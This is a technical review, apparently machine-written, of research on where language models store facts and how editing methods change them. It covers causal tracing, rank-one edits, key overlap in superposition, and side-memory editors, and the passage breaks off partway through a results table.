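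Hase and colleagues report other measures that avoid most of this problem. On paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. When they averaged the scores for the edit prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, tracing added 0.9 points, and at most layers a stronger tracing effect went with slightly worse edits. They reached the same conclusion with zsRE questions, GPT-2 XL, a ten-layer window and tracing at the last subject token only. It also held when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

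Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because a fact spread over many layers might be partly present wherever the editor writes. Even for these 74 facts, tracing added only 0.2 points.

### Changing the editing task

Tracing may have failed to predict edit success because writing in a falsehood is the wrong task to test it on. Tracing measures what restores a true answer after noise has removed it, whereas the edit installs a new answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks that resemble tracing more closely, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They also tried three other editing methods. MEMIT, Meng and colleagues' follow-up method, spreads an edit over several layers, and the other two use constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows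 how much variance in edit success the tracing results explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Rank-one edit | Largest gain for any editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.0 | 0.3 |
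| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing is the closest match to tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and has the same target answer. It has no practical use, but it produced the clearest relationship, with gains of about 3 points for the two kinds of fine-tuning. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

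The null result for Fact Erasure is weaker evidence against localised storage than it first appears. Erasure seems the most relevant to storage because suppressing an answer should be easiest where the model stores it. But an erasing edit can use any value that lowers the probability of "Spain", including one that only counteracts what other layers contribute.

### Why edits work at so many layers

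Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact. Information about a subject builds up gradually across layers, and a strong enough value at one layer can outweigh what five or ten earlier or later layers add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and they found it puzzling. Meng and colleagues had cited research in which swapping layers did little harm, but Hase and colleagues cite research in which arbitrary swaps did a lot of harm, so it ought to matter where information enters the running state.

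The search for v∗ may explain why edits can succeed at both layer 5 and layer 21. The editor runs the search separately for each layer, so each edit gets a value suited to the layers that follow. Both edits can then work even if the same vector would have different effects at the two layers, so their success is no evidence that the layers are interchangeable.

A site still has to meet two conditions. Earlier layers must already have identified the subject, or the key will not be specific to it, and enough attention layers must remain above the site to carry the new value to the end of the prompt. Early-to-middle layers meet both conditions, which could explain why they are good places to edit even for facts that the model stores elsewhere. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives some support for the second condition. It compares successful and failed edits by several methods and finds that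 attention in the middle and late layers is mostly responsible for promoting the new answer.

### Edits at random sites

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference without causal tracing. Using truthfulness as their example, they compared attention heads that researchers had good reason to choose with heads picked at random. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

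They started from an existing method called inference-time intervention and applied it to Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The method first trains a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers to questions that people often get wrong. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and, while the model writes, shifts those heads' outputs in the direction that separates true answers from false ones.

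The shifts made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The difference between the selected heads and the random ones was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many readers would have concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

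But the method had used the same activations to choose the heads and to design the shifts. Where the classifier was poor, the estimated direction was probably poor too, so the random heads may have done worse only because their edits were worse. A fair comparison would use the best possible edit at each site. Wang and Veitch approximated this by training a rank-one change to the weights that read out the chosen heads, directly optimizing it to make the model favour truthful answers over false ones more strongly. They also ran the same training without restricting it to particular heads, to find the best result they could hope for.

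With optimal edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted training, but random sets of 16 heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five had an accurate classifier. If any of several unrelated heads can control truthfulness, successfully editing one doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

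Wang and Veitch conclude that edits alone cannot provide evidence of localisation for any behaviour. One counterexample is enough to refute the general inference that a behaviour is stored wherever an edit can control it, but it doesn't show that all sites are equally good for every purpose. For example, the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

Results from rank-one editing of facts are similarly mixed. Edits at nearly every layer of GPT-J worked on the edit prompt. On harder tests, the location of the edit affected the results, both when Meng and colleagues compared layers and tokens and when Datta and colleagues compared selected layers with random ones. The random layers could include very late ones, after which few attention layers remain to carry the edit's effect forward, so their lower scores may still reflect differences in how much control each layer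 has over the output.

### Editing grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried another control in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applying the same tools to grammar instead of facts. They first used the Knowledge Neurons method, which scores individual neurons by their influence on an answer, to search the older model BERT for neurons that control "this" and "that" or "these" and "those". The method found one neuron for the singular words and one for the plural, localising them as sharply as it does facts.

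Setting these neurons to zero shifted the probabilities in the expected direction but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable. That word has no grammatical number but often occurs with plural nouns, so Niu and colleagues suspect that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

Niu and colleagues used a rank-one edit to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked, and it affected sentences about authors but not sentences about pilots. It was as precise as a successful factual edit, but few people would say the layer had previously stored a fact about authors and the verb "are". Causal tracing of grammatical prompts did not show the separate early and late sites that Meng and colleagues had described, and Niu and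 colleagues found that many factual prompts lack this pattern too.

In "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" (2024), Niu et al. report that their factual edits succeeded on 96% to 100% of edit prompts in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements. When they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they made Rome the capital of Canada, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

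That conclusion depends partly on what we call knowledge. A memory with separate keys for "toothache" and "tooth pain" would fail in this way, and Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits work in only one direction. The failures therefore don't refute the linear-memory account. The grammar edit bears more directly on location. It shows that the method can write in things that nobody counts as facts, so the method's success at a layer can't show that the layer is specialised for storing facts.

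### Is tracing the wrong measure?

Part of the dispute comes from different meanings of "localised". A survey of this research from August 2026 distinguishes three claims: that information can be read from a few parts of a model, that intervening on those parts changes the model's behaviour, and that changing a limited set of weights changes its behaviour. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Causal tracing provides evidence about the second, and rank-one editing about the third. The survey found no previous work that had rigorously measured all three together.

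A defender of MLP storage could reply that the problem lies with causal tracing, which measures where restoring activations brings an answer back. A layer that only passes on or amplifies information could score highly, while a layer that holds the fact could score poorly if other layers can substitute for it. Tracing's failure to predict edit success would then be evidence against tracing, and would not show whether MLP layers store facts. Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They think tracing gives insight into which states carry factual information, and that where to intervene is a different question.

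The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, which used the agreement between tracing and editing as support. If tracing doesn't measure storage, that agreement can't show that the edited layers stored the facts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the technique objects that the two tests weren't independent, because the method edits the site that tracing identifies. It suggests that stronger evidence would come from a separate method, such as an analysis of the weights, that picked out the same site. The objection is slightly overstated, because Meng and colleagues also tried editing at layers and tokens that tracing had not favoured. Still, edits in GPT-J succeeded at almost every layer, and that result doesn't depend on tracing.

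### Choosing sites by their role in recall

A more ambitious reply is that localisation does help editing if researchers find the right components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, divide factual recall into a lookup stage, in which MLP layers add a subject's attributes to the running state, and an extraction stage, which turns those attributes into an answer. They argue that tracing tends to pick out extraction components because it scores components by their effect on the output. Editing those components might change one way of expressing a fact but leave the fact available for other ways of expressing it.

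They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the running state after each layer, and took the lookup stage to be the layers where accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. For CounterFact, they identified the components that act directly on the output, then the MLP layers that supply those components with information. They then edited the chosen components with ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment tests where to edit but not the rank-one formula.

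The choice of components to edit made little difference on the prompts used for the edits, but it mattered when the format changed. After the researchers assigned new sports to some athletes, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport on multiple-choice questions more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%. Lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions on CounterFact.

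In a related experiment, models were trained to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remained, so lower numbers mean more forgetting.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Attribution patching (a fast approximation to tracing) | 0.0 | 76.7 |
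| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |

Tracing did badly here, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found by other means. The case for the lookup layers is less clear. Training random components failed even on the original prompt, so we can't tell from this row how an equally effective edit at a random site would do. Training the whole model came fairly close to training the lookup layers. If the multiple-choice questions offered four sports, as in the editing tasks, guessing would score 25%, so a model scoring 11% may have learned to avoid the word "basketball" without losing more of the fact than a model scoring 27.9%.

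Guo and colleagues also checked how easily edited models could relearn the original answers. They retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the sites chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. However, editing random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers or the whole model gave results competitive with editing the lookup layers. The large gap therefore reflects the weakness of the traced sites more than any special property of the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model relearned more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between the sites.

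The multiple-choice results are still the best evidence here that location matters. They also suggest why earlier comparisons found so little difference between sites. An edit at almost any site succeeds on the edit prompt, but changing the format can reveal which edits affected something shared by several routes to the answer.

### Controls that would make an edit evidence of storage

For every edit, researchers should make the same change at other layers and tokens and in attention matrices, including some sites chosen at random, using the same optimisation and the same limit on the edit's size. They should then compare the sites' scores on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects and new formats. If the proposed site does no better than the random ones, the edit gives no reason to think the fact is stored there rather than elsewhere.

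A second control is to use an independent measure of storage to predict, before any editing, which layer holds each fact. Edits to that fact should then work best at the predicted layer. The test has to compare individual facts rather than averages, since layer 18 could be the best place to edit most facts simply because it lies between the recognition of the subject and the attention that reads its properties. Hase and colleagues ran this test with tracing and with zeroing, and neither predicted where edits would work best, but a better measure might.

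The most direct control would be to remove an association from a matrix without writing in another answer. If the matrix stores the fact, the model should lose that fact and keep neighbouring ones, and the same removal elsewhere should do much less. The usual rank-one edit doesn't test this, because it writes in a competing answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues came closer when they set MLP outputs to zero and most of the subject's attributes disappeared, but they zeroed ten layers at once and removed everything those layers contributed about the subject. The rank-one edits that Hase and colleagues used for Fact Erasure specified no new answer, but they could still succeed by counteracting what other layers supply.

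## The case that the memory is linear but overcrowded

The linear-memory model offers an explanation for failed edits as well as successful ones. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when an editor applies Meng and colleagues' formula many times. They argue that a layer holds keys for more facts than it has orthogonal directions, so editing one value also disturbs others. The disturbance from one edit may be too small to notice, but it accumulates. Hu and colleagues call this the fundamental reason why long series of edits ruin a model.

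### More keys than directions

A space with N dimensions can hold at most N vectors that are all at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the idea came from studies of word embeddings, and researchers demonstrated it in a small artificial network in 2022. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a layer of three neurons, which can represent three features without interference, but six only if their directions overlap.

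In high dimensions the overlaps can be small. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a typical overlap of √(1/m) between vectors with m entries, and notes that up to roughly m²/2 vectors can have overlaps this small. With 4,096 entries, that would be about 8 million vectors with overlaps of about 0.016.

### How the disturbances add up

Let W₀ be the original matrix and Wᵢ the matrix after edit i. Each edit applies the rank-one formula to the matrix that the previous edit left behind:

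Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ), where rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ

The vector rᵢ is the residual of edit i. To find the effect of n edits on an old fact that nobody edited, add up the changes and multiply by that fact's key kⱼ:

(Wₙ − W₀)kⱼ = p(k₁, kⱼ)r₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)r₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)rₙ

Here p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) is the same whitened overlap as for a single edit. Hu and colleagues call the sum the interference term. The residuals can't be zero, or there would be nothing to edit. The old fact is therefore guaranteed to stay unchanged only if every overlap is zero.

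A fact that the editor has itself changed, at step j, has a shorter sum. Edit j sets its value exactly, and only later edits can disturb it:

(Wₙ − Wⱼ)kⱼ = p(kⱼ₊₁, kⱼ)rⱼ₊₁ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)rₙ

After 100 edits, later edits have disturbed the first edited fact 99 times and the last one not at all. Early edits should therefore degrade more than late ones.

The formula doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the interference grows linearly and tends to infinity. Linear growth requires the terms to keep pointing in roughly the same direction. If the overlaps have mixed signs and the residuals point in unrelated directions, the terms partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of edits. A hundred edits would then cause about ten times as much interference as one.

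### Whitening and the three-key example

Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which spreads the keys as a group equally in all directions. The overlap p is the dot product of two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. The overlap can be zero even when the original keys are far from orthogonal.

Take the earlier three-key memory, with k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₃ = (0, 1). Here

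C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64] and C⁻¹ = [0.82, −0.24; −0.24, 0.68]

For an edit to k₁, the denominator of p is k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ = 0.82. The numerator is 0.82 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.30 for k₂ and −0.24 for k₃. The overlaps are therefore 0.37 and −0.29, which account for the earlier shifts of 0.73 and −0.59 when the residual was 2. The same calculation for the other keys gives this table.

| Edited key | Effect on k₁ | Effect on k₂ | Effect on k₃ |
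|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| k₂ | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| k₃ | −0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |

Suppose the editor changes the value for k₁ and then the value for k₂, again with a residual of 2. The value for k₂ is now exactly right, but the value for k₁ has moved by 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 from its edited value. In the opposite order, the value for k₂ would be wrong, but by only 0.73. The overlaps are not symmetric because k₂ lies between the other two keys and is harder to change separately.

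Overcrowding makes some overlap between keys unavoidable. Each key has a value hᵢ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, where C is summed over all the stored keys. These values add up to N, and the squared overlaps from an edited key to the others add up to 1/hᵢ − 1. With N linearly independent keys, every h is 1 and the overlaps are zero. In the example, which has three keys in two dimensions, the h values are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.68. They add up to 2, so they can't all be 1, and some overlaps must be nonzero.

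The same identities imply that if a memory has many more keys than dimensions and all keys have similar h values, the root-mean-square overlap is close to 1/√N, however many keys there are. Adding facts to such a memory increases the number of facts that each edit disturbs, but not the typical disturbance to each one.

### Overlaps in eleven models

Hu and colleagues measured p in every layer of eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama-2, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 128 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly, read each key at the last token of the subject's name, and estimated C from Wikipedia text. This gave 16,256 overlaps per layer between different facts.

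Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. In each case the distribution had a sharp peak at zero, a mean of zero and heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but those between unwhitened keys did not.

Some overlap is unsurprising, since real vectors are almost never exactly orthogonal. The trend with model size is more informative. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models tended to have sharper peaks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge more orthogonally as their capacity grows.

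Geometry alone could produce much of this trend. Keys have 3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, so the 1/√N estimate gives typical overlaps of about 0.018 and 0.008. The larger model's keys would appear more orthogonal even if training had done nothing to separate its facts.

Their summary statistic, kurtosis, is also a poor measure of how close the overlaps are to zero. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from rare extreme values, and halving every overlap would leave it unchanged. It can rise when typical overlaps shrink but a few large ones don't.

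Something like this happened in GPT-J's first layer. Seven pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13. The pairs included Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The subjects in all seven pairs have names that end alike. GPT-J's first MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding, so subjects whose names end in the same token must have identical keys there, whatever the model knows about them. Hu and colleagues instead interpret such pairs as closely related knowledge. Spelling also seems to explain some of the strongest overlaps in the first layer of GPT-2 Large, such as 0.37 for the Honda CBX motorcycle and the video game Final Fantasy X.

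Keys that draw on earlier tokens can reflect meaning too. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for Llama-2 keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for the basketball player Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended with the name "Kobe". The researchers did not divide their scores by the edited key's squared length, so the scores can't be read as values of p.

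*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) instead concludes from near-orthogonality that editors don't need the covariance correction. It describes a new subject's key as naturally orthogonal to the keys of existing subjects.

### Does overlap predict which facts break?

In their one editing experiment, Hu and colleagues applied rank-one edits to GPT-J in sequence and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. The confidence fell until the model lost those facts. The separate measurements show that keys overlap, but Hu and colleagues did not check whether the facts with the largest overlaps failed first, so the evidence doesn't show that overlap caused the damage.

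The typical overlap also looks too small to explain rapid failure by itself. Hu and colleagues report severe degradation after dozens or hundreds of edits. With a typical overlap of 0.008 and residuals of equal size in unrelated directions, 100 edits would shift an average old value by about 8% of one residual, or about 80% if all the shifts pointed the same way. Overcrowding can therefore explain the failure only if the residuals line up or grow, or if unusually large overlaps matter more than typical ones.

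Later studies come closer to testing individual facts. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports results for pairs of edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT, a multi-layer method. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The interference formula predicts this, because with an overlap of 1 the later edit's change applies in full to the earlier fact.

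For less extreme overlaps, the evidence is correlational. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found more damage among facts whose keys were closer to the edited fact's key. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) compares activation overlap with gradient similarity, a predictor of edits' side effects proposed in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). Activation overlap had a rank correlation with these side effects that was 62.2% higher on average. But facts with similar activations often have related meanings, so these results don't isolate the effect of the keys.

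### Overlap and forgetting in fine-tuning

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues studied why models forget old facts when they learn new ones. One of their experiments varied the overlap deliberately, though with fine-tuning instead of rank-one edits. In a preliminary experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

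For the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two intermediate sets, pieces of identifiers replaced one or two tokens of the realistic names. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of each set were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts from each set and measured how much its accuracy on real places fell.

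| Names of the new places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model learned all the new facts in every condition, so differences in learning cannot explain the differences in forgetting. A million new facts with realistic place names caused a loss of 39 points, while facts with identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points at any scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or identifiers barely changed these losses, which stayed at 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and 4 points for identifiers.

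Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a linear associative memory. In their simplified model, a training step on a new fact adds a multiple of (u − ū)kᵀ to the memory, where k is the new subject's key, u is the output direction of the new answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The effect on an old fact is proportional to the dot product of the old and new subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. The dot product is unwhitened because ordinary gradient descent does not multiply by C⁻¹.

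They also derive an approximate rule for when an old fact is lost. The risk rises with the learning rate and with the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and all the new keys. It falls with the margin by which the old answer outscored the alternatives. The typical disturbance grows with the square root of that sum, so at a fixed level of overlap it grows with the square root of the number of new facts.

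The researchers describe their account as qualitative: it predicts how the conditions rank but not the amount of forgetting. The derivation assumes that each new fact has a different answer, although countries repeat as answers in the experiment. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but after training on realistic names, the representations of old places in a middle layer had drifted by a cosine distance of about 11%, compared with about 5% for identifiers. Some old facts may therefore have become inaccessible because their keys moved, even if their values survived. Rank-one edits to a single layer cannot cause this, because the keys entering that layer depend only on earlier computations.

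The "memory" in this account is also an abstraction for the whole network, not a single down-projection. In the preliminary setup, the model learned 94.1% of the unknown facts when only the MLP layers were trained, but 8.6% when only their down-projections were trained. The results support overlap as a cause of forgetting, but they don't show that the facts are stored in the matrix that rank-one editing changes.

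These results also require a change to the idea of overcrowding. A million identifiers vastly outnumber the dimensions of any layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet the model learned facts about all of them with little damage to its knowledge of real places, so it still had room overall. Interference arose where new keys were close to existing ones, which suggests that only some regions of the memory are crowded.

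In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts and recorded which other facts changed from right to wrong. Facts whose answers also appeared in many other facts were more likely to be lost. Similarity in the spelling of the two subjects' names barely predicted these errors (correlation 0.05), although the few pairs with nearly identical names had a much higher error rate than the least similar pairs (63.5% compared with 35.1%). Spelling is a crude substitute for key overlap, but key overlap alone doesn't explain why the popularity of an answer should matter.

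### Predictions that distinguish this view

The interference formula, like the edit formula, holds for any matrix, so checking that outputs shift by p times the residual would give no evidence about storage. The view becomes testable when it includes the claim that edits fail because of these shifts.

If that is right, the old facts with the largest shifts predicted before editing should break first, after accounting for how confident the model was in each. Editing a fact about one subject should affect facts about another subject if their keys overlap, even when their meanings are unrelated, but closely related subjects with nearly orthogonal keys should not affect each other. We would have no particular reason to expect this pattern if models break mainly because of a flaw in the editing procedure.

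If the memory is overcrowded, removing the overlap between an edit and a chosen set of old keys, as null-space projection is meant to do, should protect the facts stored under those keys while leaving others at risk. A model with wider MLP layers should tolerate more edits of the same size, because its keys typically overlap less. If a model collapses just as quickly after an editor has removed the overlaps, overcrowding is not the main cause.

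Removing all overlap would not make editing perfect, because the same subject can produce different keys in different contexts or under another name, and an edit has to reach those keys too. *TANSAR* (2026) attributes both successful paraphrases and crosstalk to correlated keys. Yan and colleagues accordingly require high overlap among keys for the same subject and low overlap with all others. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that perfect generalisation and perfect specificity cannot both be achieved beyond a certain number of edits, assuming overlaps of order 1/√d in a d-dimensional space. On this view, an editor that reaches more phrasings of a fact should also disturb more neighbouring facts, unless it changes the keys themselves.

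## The case for storing new facts outside the original weights

Overlapping keys cause interference only because old and new facts share a matrix. Several research groups therefore leave the trained weights unchanged and put edits in a side memory, a separate store with a rule for when the model should consult it. Their argument doesn't depend on what the original matrix stores. Any write to that matrix can disturb other outputs, and the edited matrix contains no record of which edit changed which numbers. A side memory can leave responses to unrelated prompts unchanged, and some designs let the owner list or delete individual edits.

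### A classifier and a second model

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduces SERAC, a method that stores edits entirely outside the original model. A classifier predicts whether each prompt falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small second model takes the edit and the prompt as input and produces the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers.

SERAC's two parts are trained separately. The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and a prompt, labelled 1 if the edit should affect the answer and 0 if not. The second model learns to produce the right answer when given an edit and a prompt that the edit should affect. Unlike rank-one editing, SERAC therefore learns which prompts an edit should affect, but someone has to supply the training examples. The early demonstrations were also small, with at most 75 edits according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*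 (2022), which introduced the multi-layer editor MEMIT.

### A codebook inside one layer

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) moved the store inside the model. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the layer's input when the model processed the edit prompt. In GPT-style models, the method acts at the prompt's final token. When a new prompt arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance. If the distance is less than that entry's radius, the entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. GRACE learns each value by 100 steps of gradient descent towards the desired answer, with the model's own weights frozen.

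Suppose states have only two entries, and an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has stored the key (3, 4). The table gives invented states for four prompts and shows which match the key at each of two radii.

| Prompt | State | Distance | Radius 1 | Radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of | (3, 4) | 0 | match | match |
| The Space Needle is located in the city of | (3.3, 4.4) | 0.5 | match | match |
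| The Smith Tower is in the city of | (4.2, 2.4) | 2 | no match | match |
| To see the Space Needle, fly to | (1.2, 6.4) | 3 | no match | match |

With a radius of 1, the edit applies to the close paraphrase and leaves the Smith Tower, another Seattle building, in Seattle, but it misses the looser paraphrase. A radius of 3.5 captures the looser paraphrase but also puts the Smith Tower in Paris. No radius gets all four right, because the Smith Tower is closer to the key than the looser paraphrase is. Fixing this would require a different way of computing keys.

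Later edits can also change the radii. If a new edit falls near an existing entry and has the same answer, GRACE widens the old entry's radius instead of adding an entry. If the answers differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. Suppose the radius is 3.5 and a second edit corrects the mistake about the Smith Tower. Both radii become 1, and the looser paraphrase no longer matches the Space Needle's entry.

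Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 successive edits to T5, a model with 60 million parameters, and found that a larger initial radius improved answers to unseen rephrasings and kept the codebook smaller, but interfered more with unrelated questions. In another test, 1,000 edits to T5 needed only 137 codebook entries because many edits shared an answer and lay close together.

They also compared GRACE with rank-one editing on 1,392 successive corrections to GPT-2 XL, each replacing an invented sentence in a biography. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary web text, perplexity rose from 16.0 to 30.3 after the rank-one edits but stayed at 15.8 with GRACE. On the corrected sentences, perplexity fell from 132.7 to 103.8 with rank-one edits and to 7.1 with GRACE. GRACE's codebook needed 1,341 entries because nearly every correction was a unique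 sentence.

### Separate weights with a router

*WISE* (2024) copies one MLP matrix W and trains all edits into the copy, W′. For a prompt with key k, a router measures the size of (W′ − W)k, which is how much the copy's output differs from the original's. If the difference is large, the model uses the copy. In a test with 1,000 zsRE queries, nearly all unrelated queries had a difference below 10, while edit prompts and unseen paraphrases went to the copy.

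To limit interference among edits, the method trains groups of them in separate shards, each confined to part of the matrix, and merges the shards into one side memory. If it runs out of masks for new shards, it can allocate more masks. It can also keep several side memories and choose among them for each prompt.

This design protects the old facts, but the new ones can still interfere with one another because the difference W′ − W is also a matrix that receives keys. The same weights hold the new answers and determine when the model uses them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues argue in *DKME* that this entanglement of addressing and storage is a key reason memory-based editors forget.

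*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more fully. It adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, alongside the down-projection. For each edit, the method averages the key vectors over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for unrelated prompts, selects the largest entries and shuffles their positions in a fixed way. This gives a mask that selects 4,096 of the 14,336 columns in Llama-3-8B. The edit changes only those columns of the new matrix, and the editor saves the mask. For a new prompt, the method computes a mask in the same way and finds the saved mask that overlaps most with it. If the two masks share at least 40% of their selected positions, the model applies the saved mask to the new matrix. Otherwise it ignores the new matrix.

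The edited facts still share weights. Two random masks of this size would share 29% of their positions, and after 1,000 edits the average column has been used in 286 of them. However, an explicit comparison determines which combination of columns the model uses.

Wang and colleagues also changed how they chose the masks while keeping the storage the same. When they derived each mask from the exact input, so that similar prompts got unrelated masks, Llama-3-8B still scored 95% on edit prompts after 1,000 edits, but it scored 31% on paraphrases, compared with 85% for the standard masks. The choice of masks alone can therefore determine whether an edit generalises.

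### An in-weight edit as a lookup

Fei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralDB*, point out that in-weight editing already works like a lookup. After a batch of edits with keys K₁ and residuals R₁, the edited matrix returns

(W + Δ)k = Wk + R₁ω, where ω = K₁ᵀSk

Each entry of ω is the share of one edit's residual that the output receives. The matrix S depends on the editor, and for MEMIT it is

S = (K₁K₁ᵀ + βK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

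where K₀ holds keys sampled from Wikipedia and β sets how strongly the edit protects them. For a single edit with key k₁, writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, this gives

ω = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k / (β + k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

As β approaches zero, ω becomes the whitened overlap p. Fei and colleagues measured these weights after 1,000 CounterFact edits and found that they were close to zero for the wrong edits and much higher for the right one. For AlphaEdit, an in-weight editor that uses null-space projection, the weight on the right edit was close to 1.

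NeuralDB replaces this weighted sum with a lookup that adds at most one residual. It stores the keys and residuals in a list and finds the stored key with the highest cosine similarity to the incoming key. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the model adds that key's residual to Wk. Otherwise it adds nothing, so small overlaps cannot accumulate.

The table shows results on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B, as percentages.

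| Editor | Facts edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
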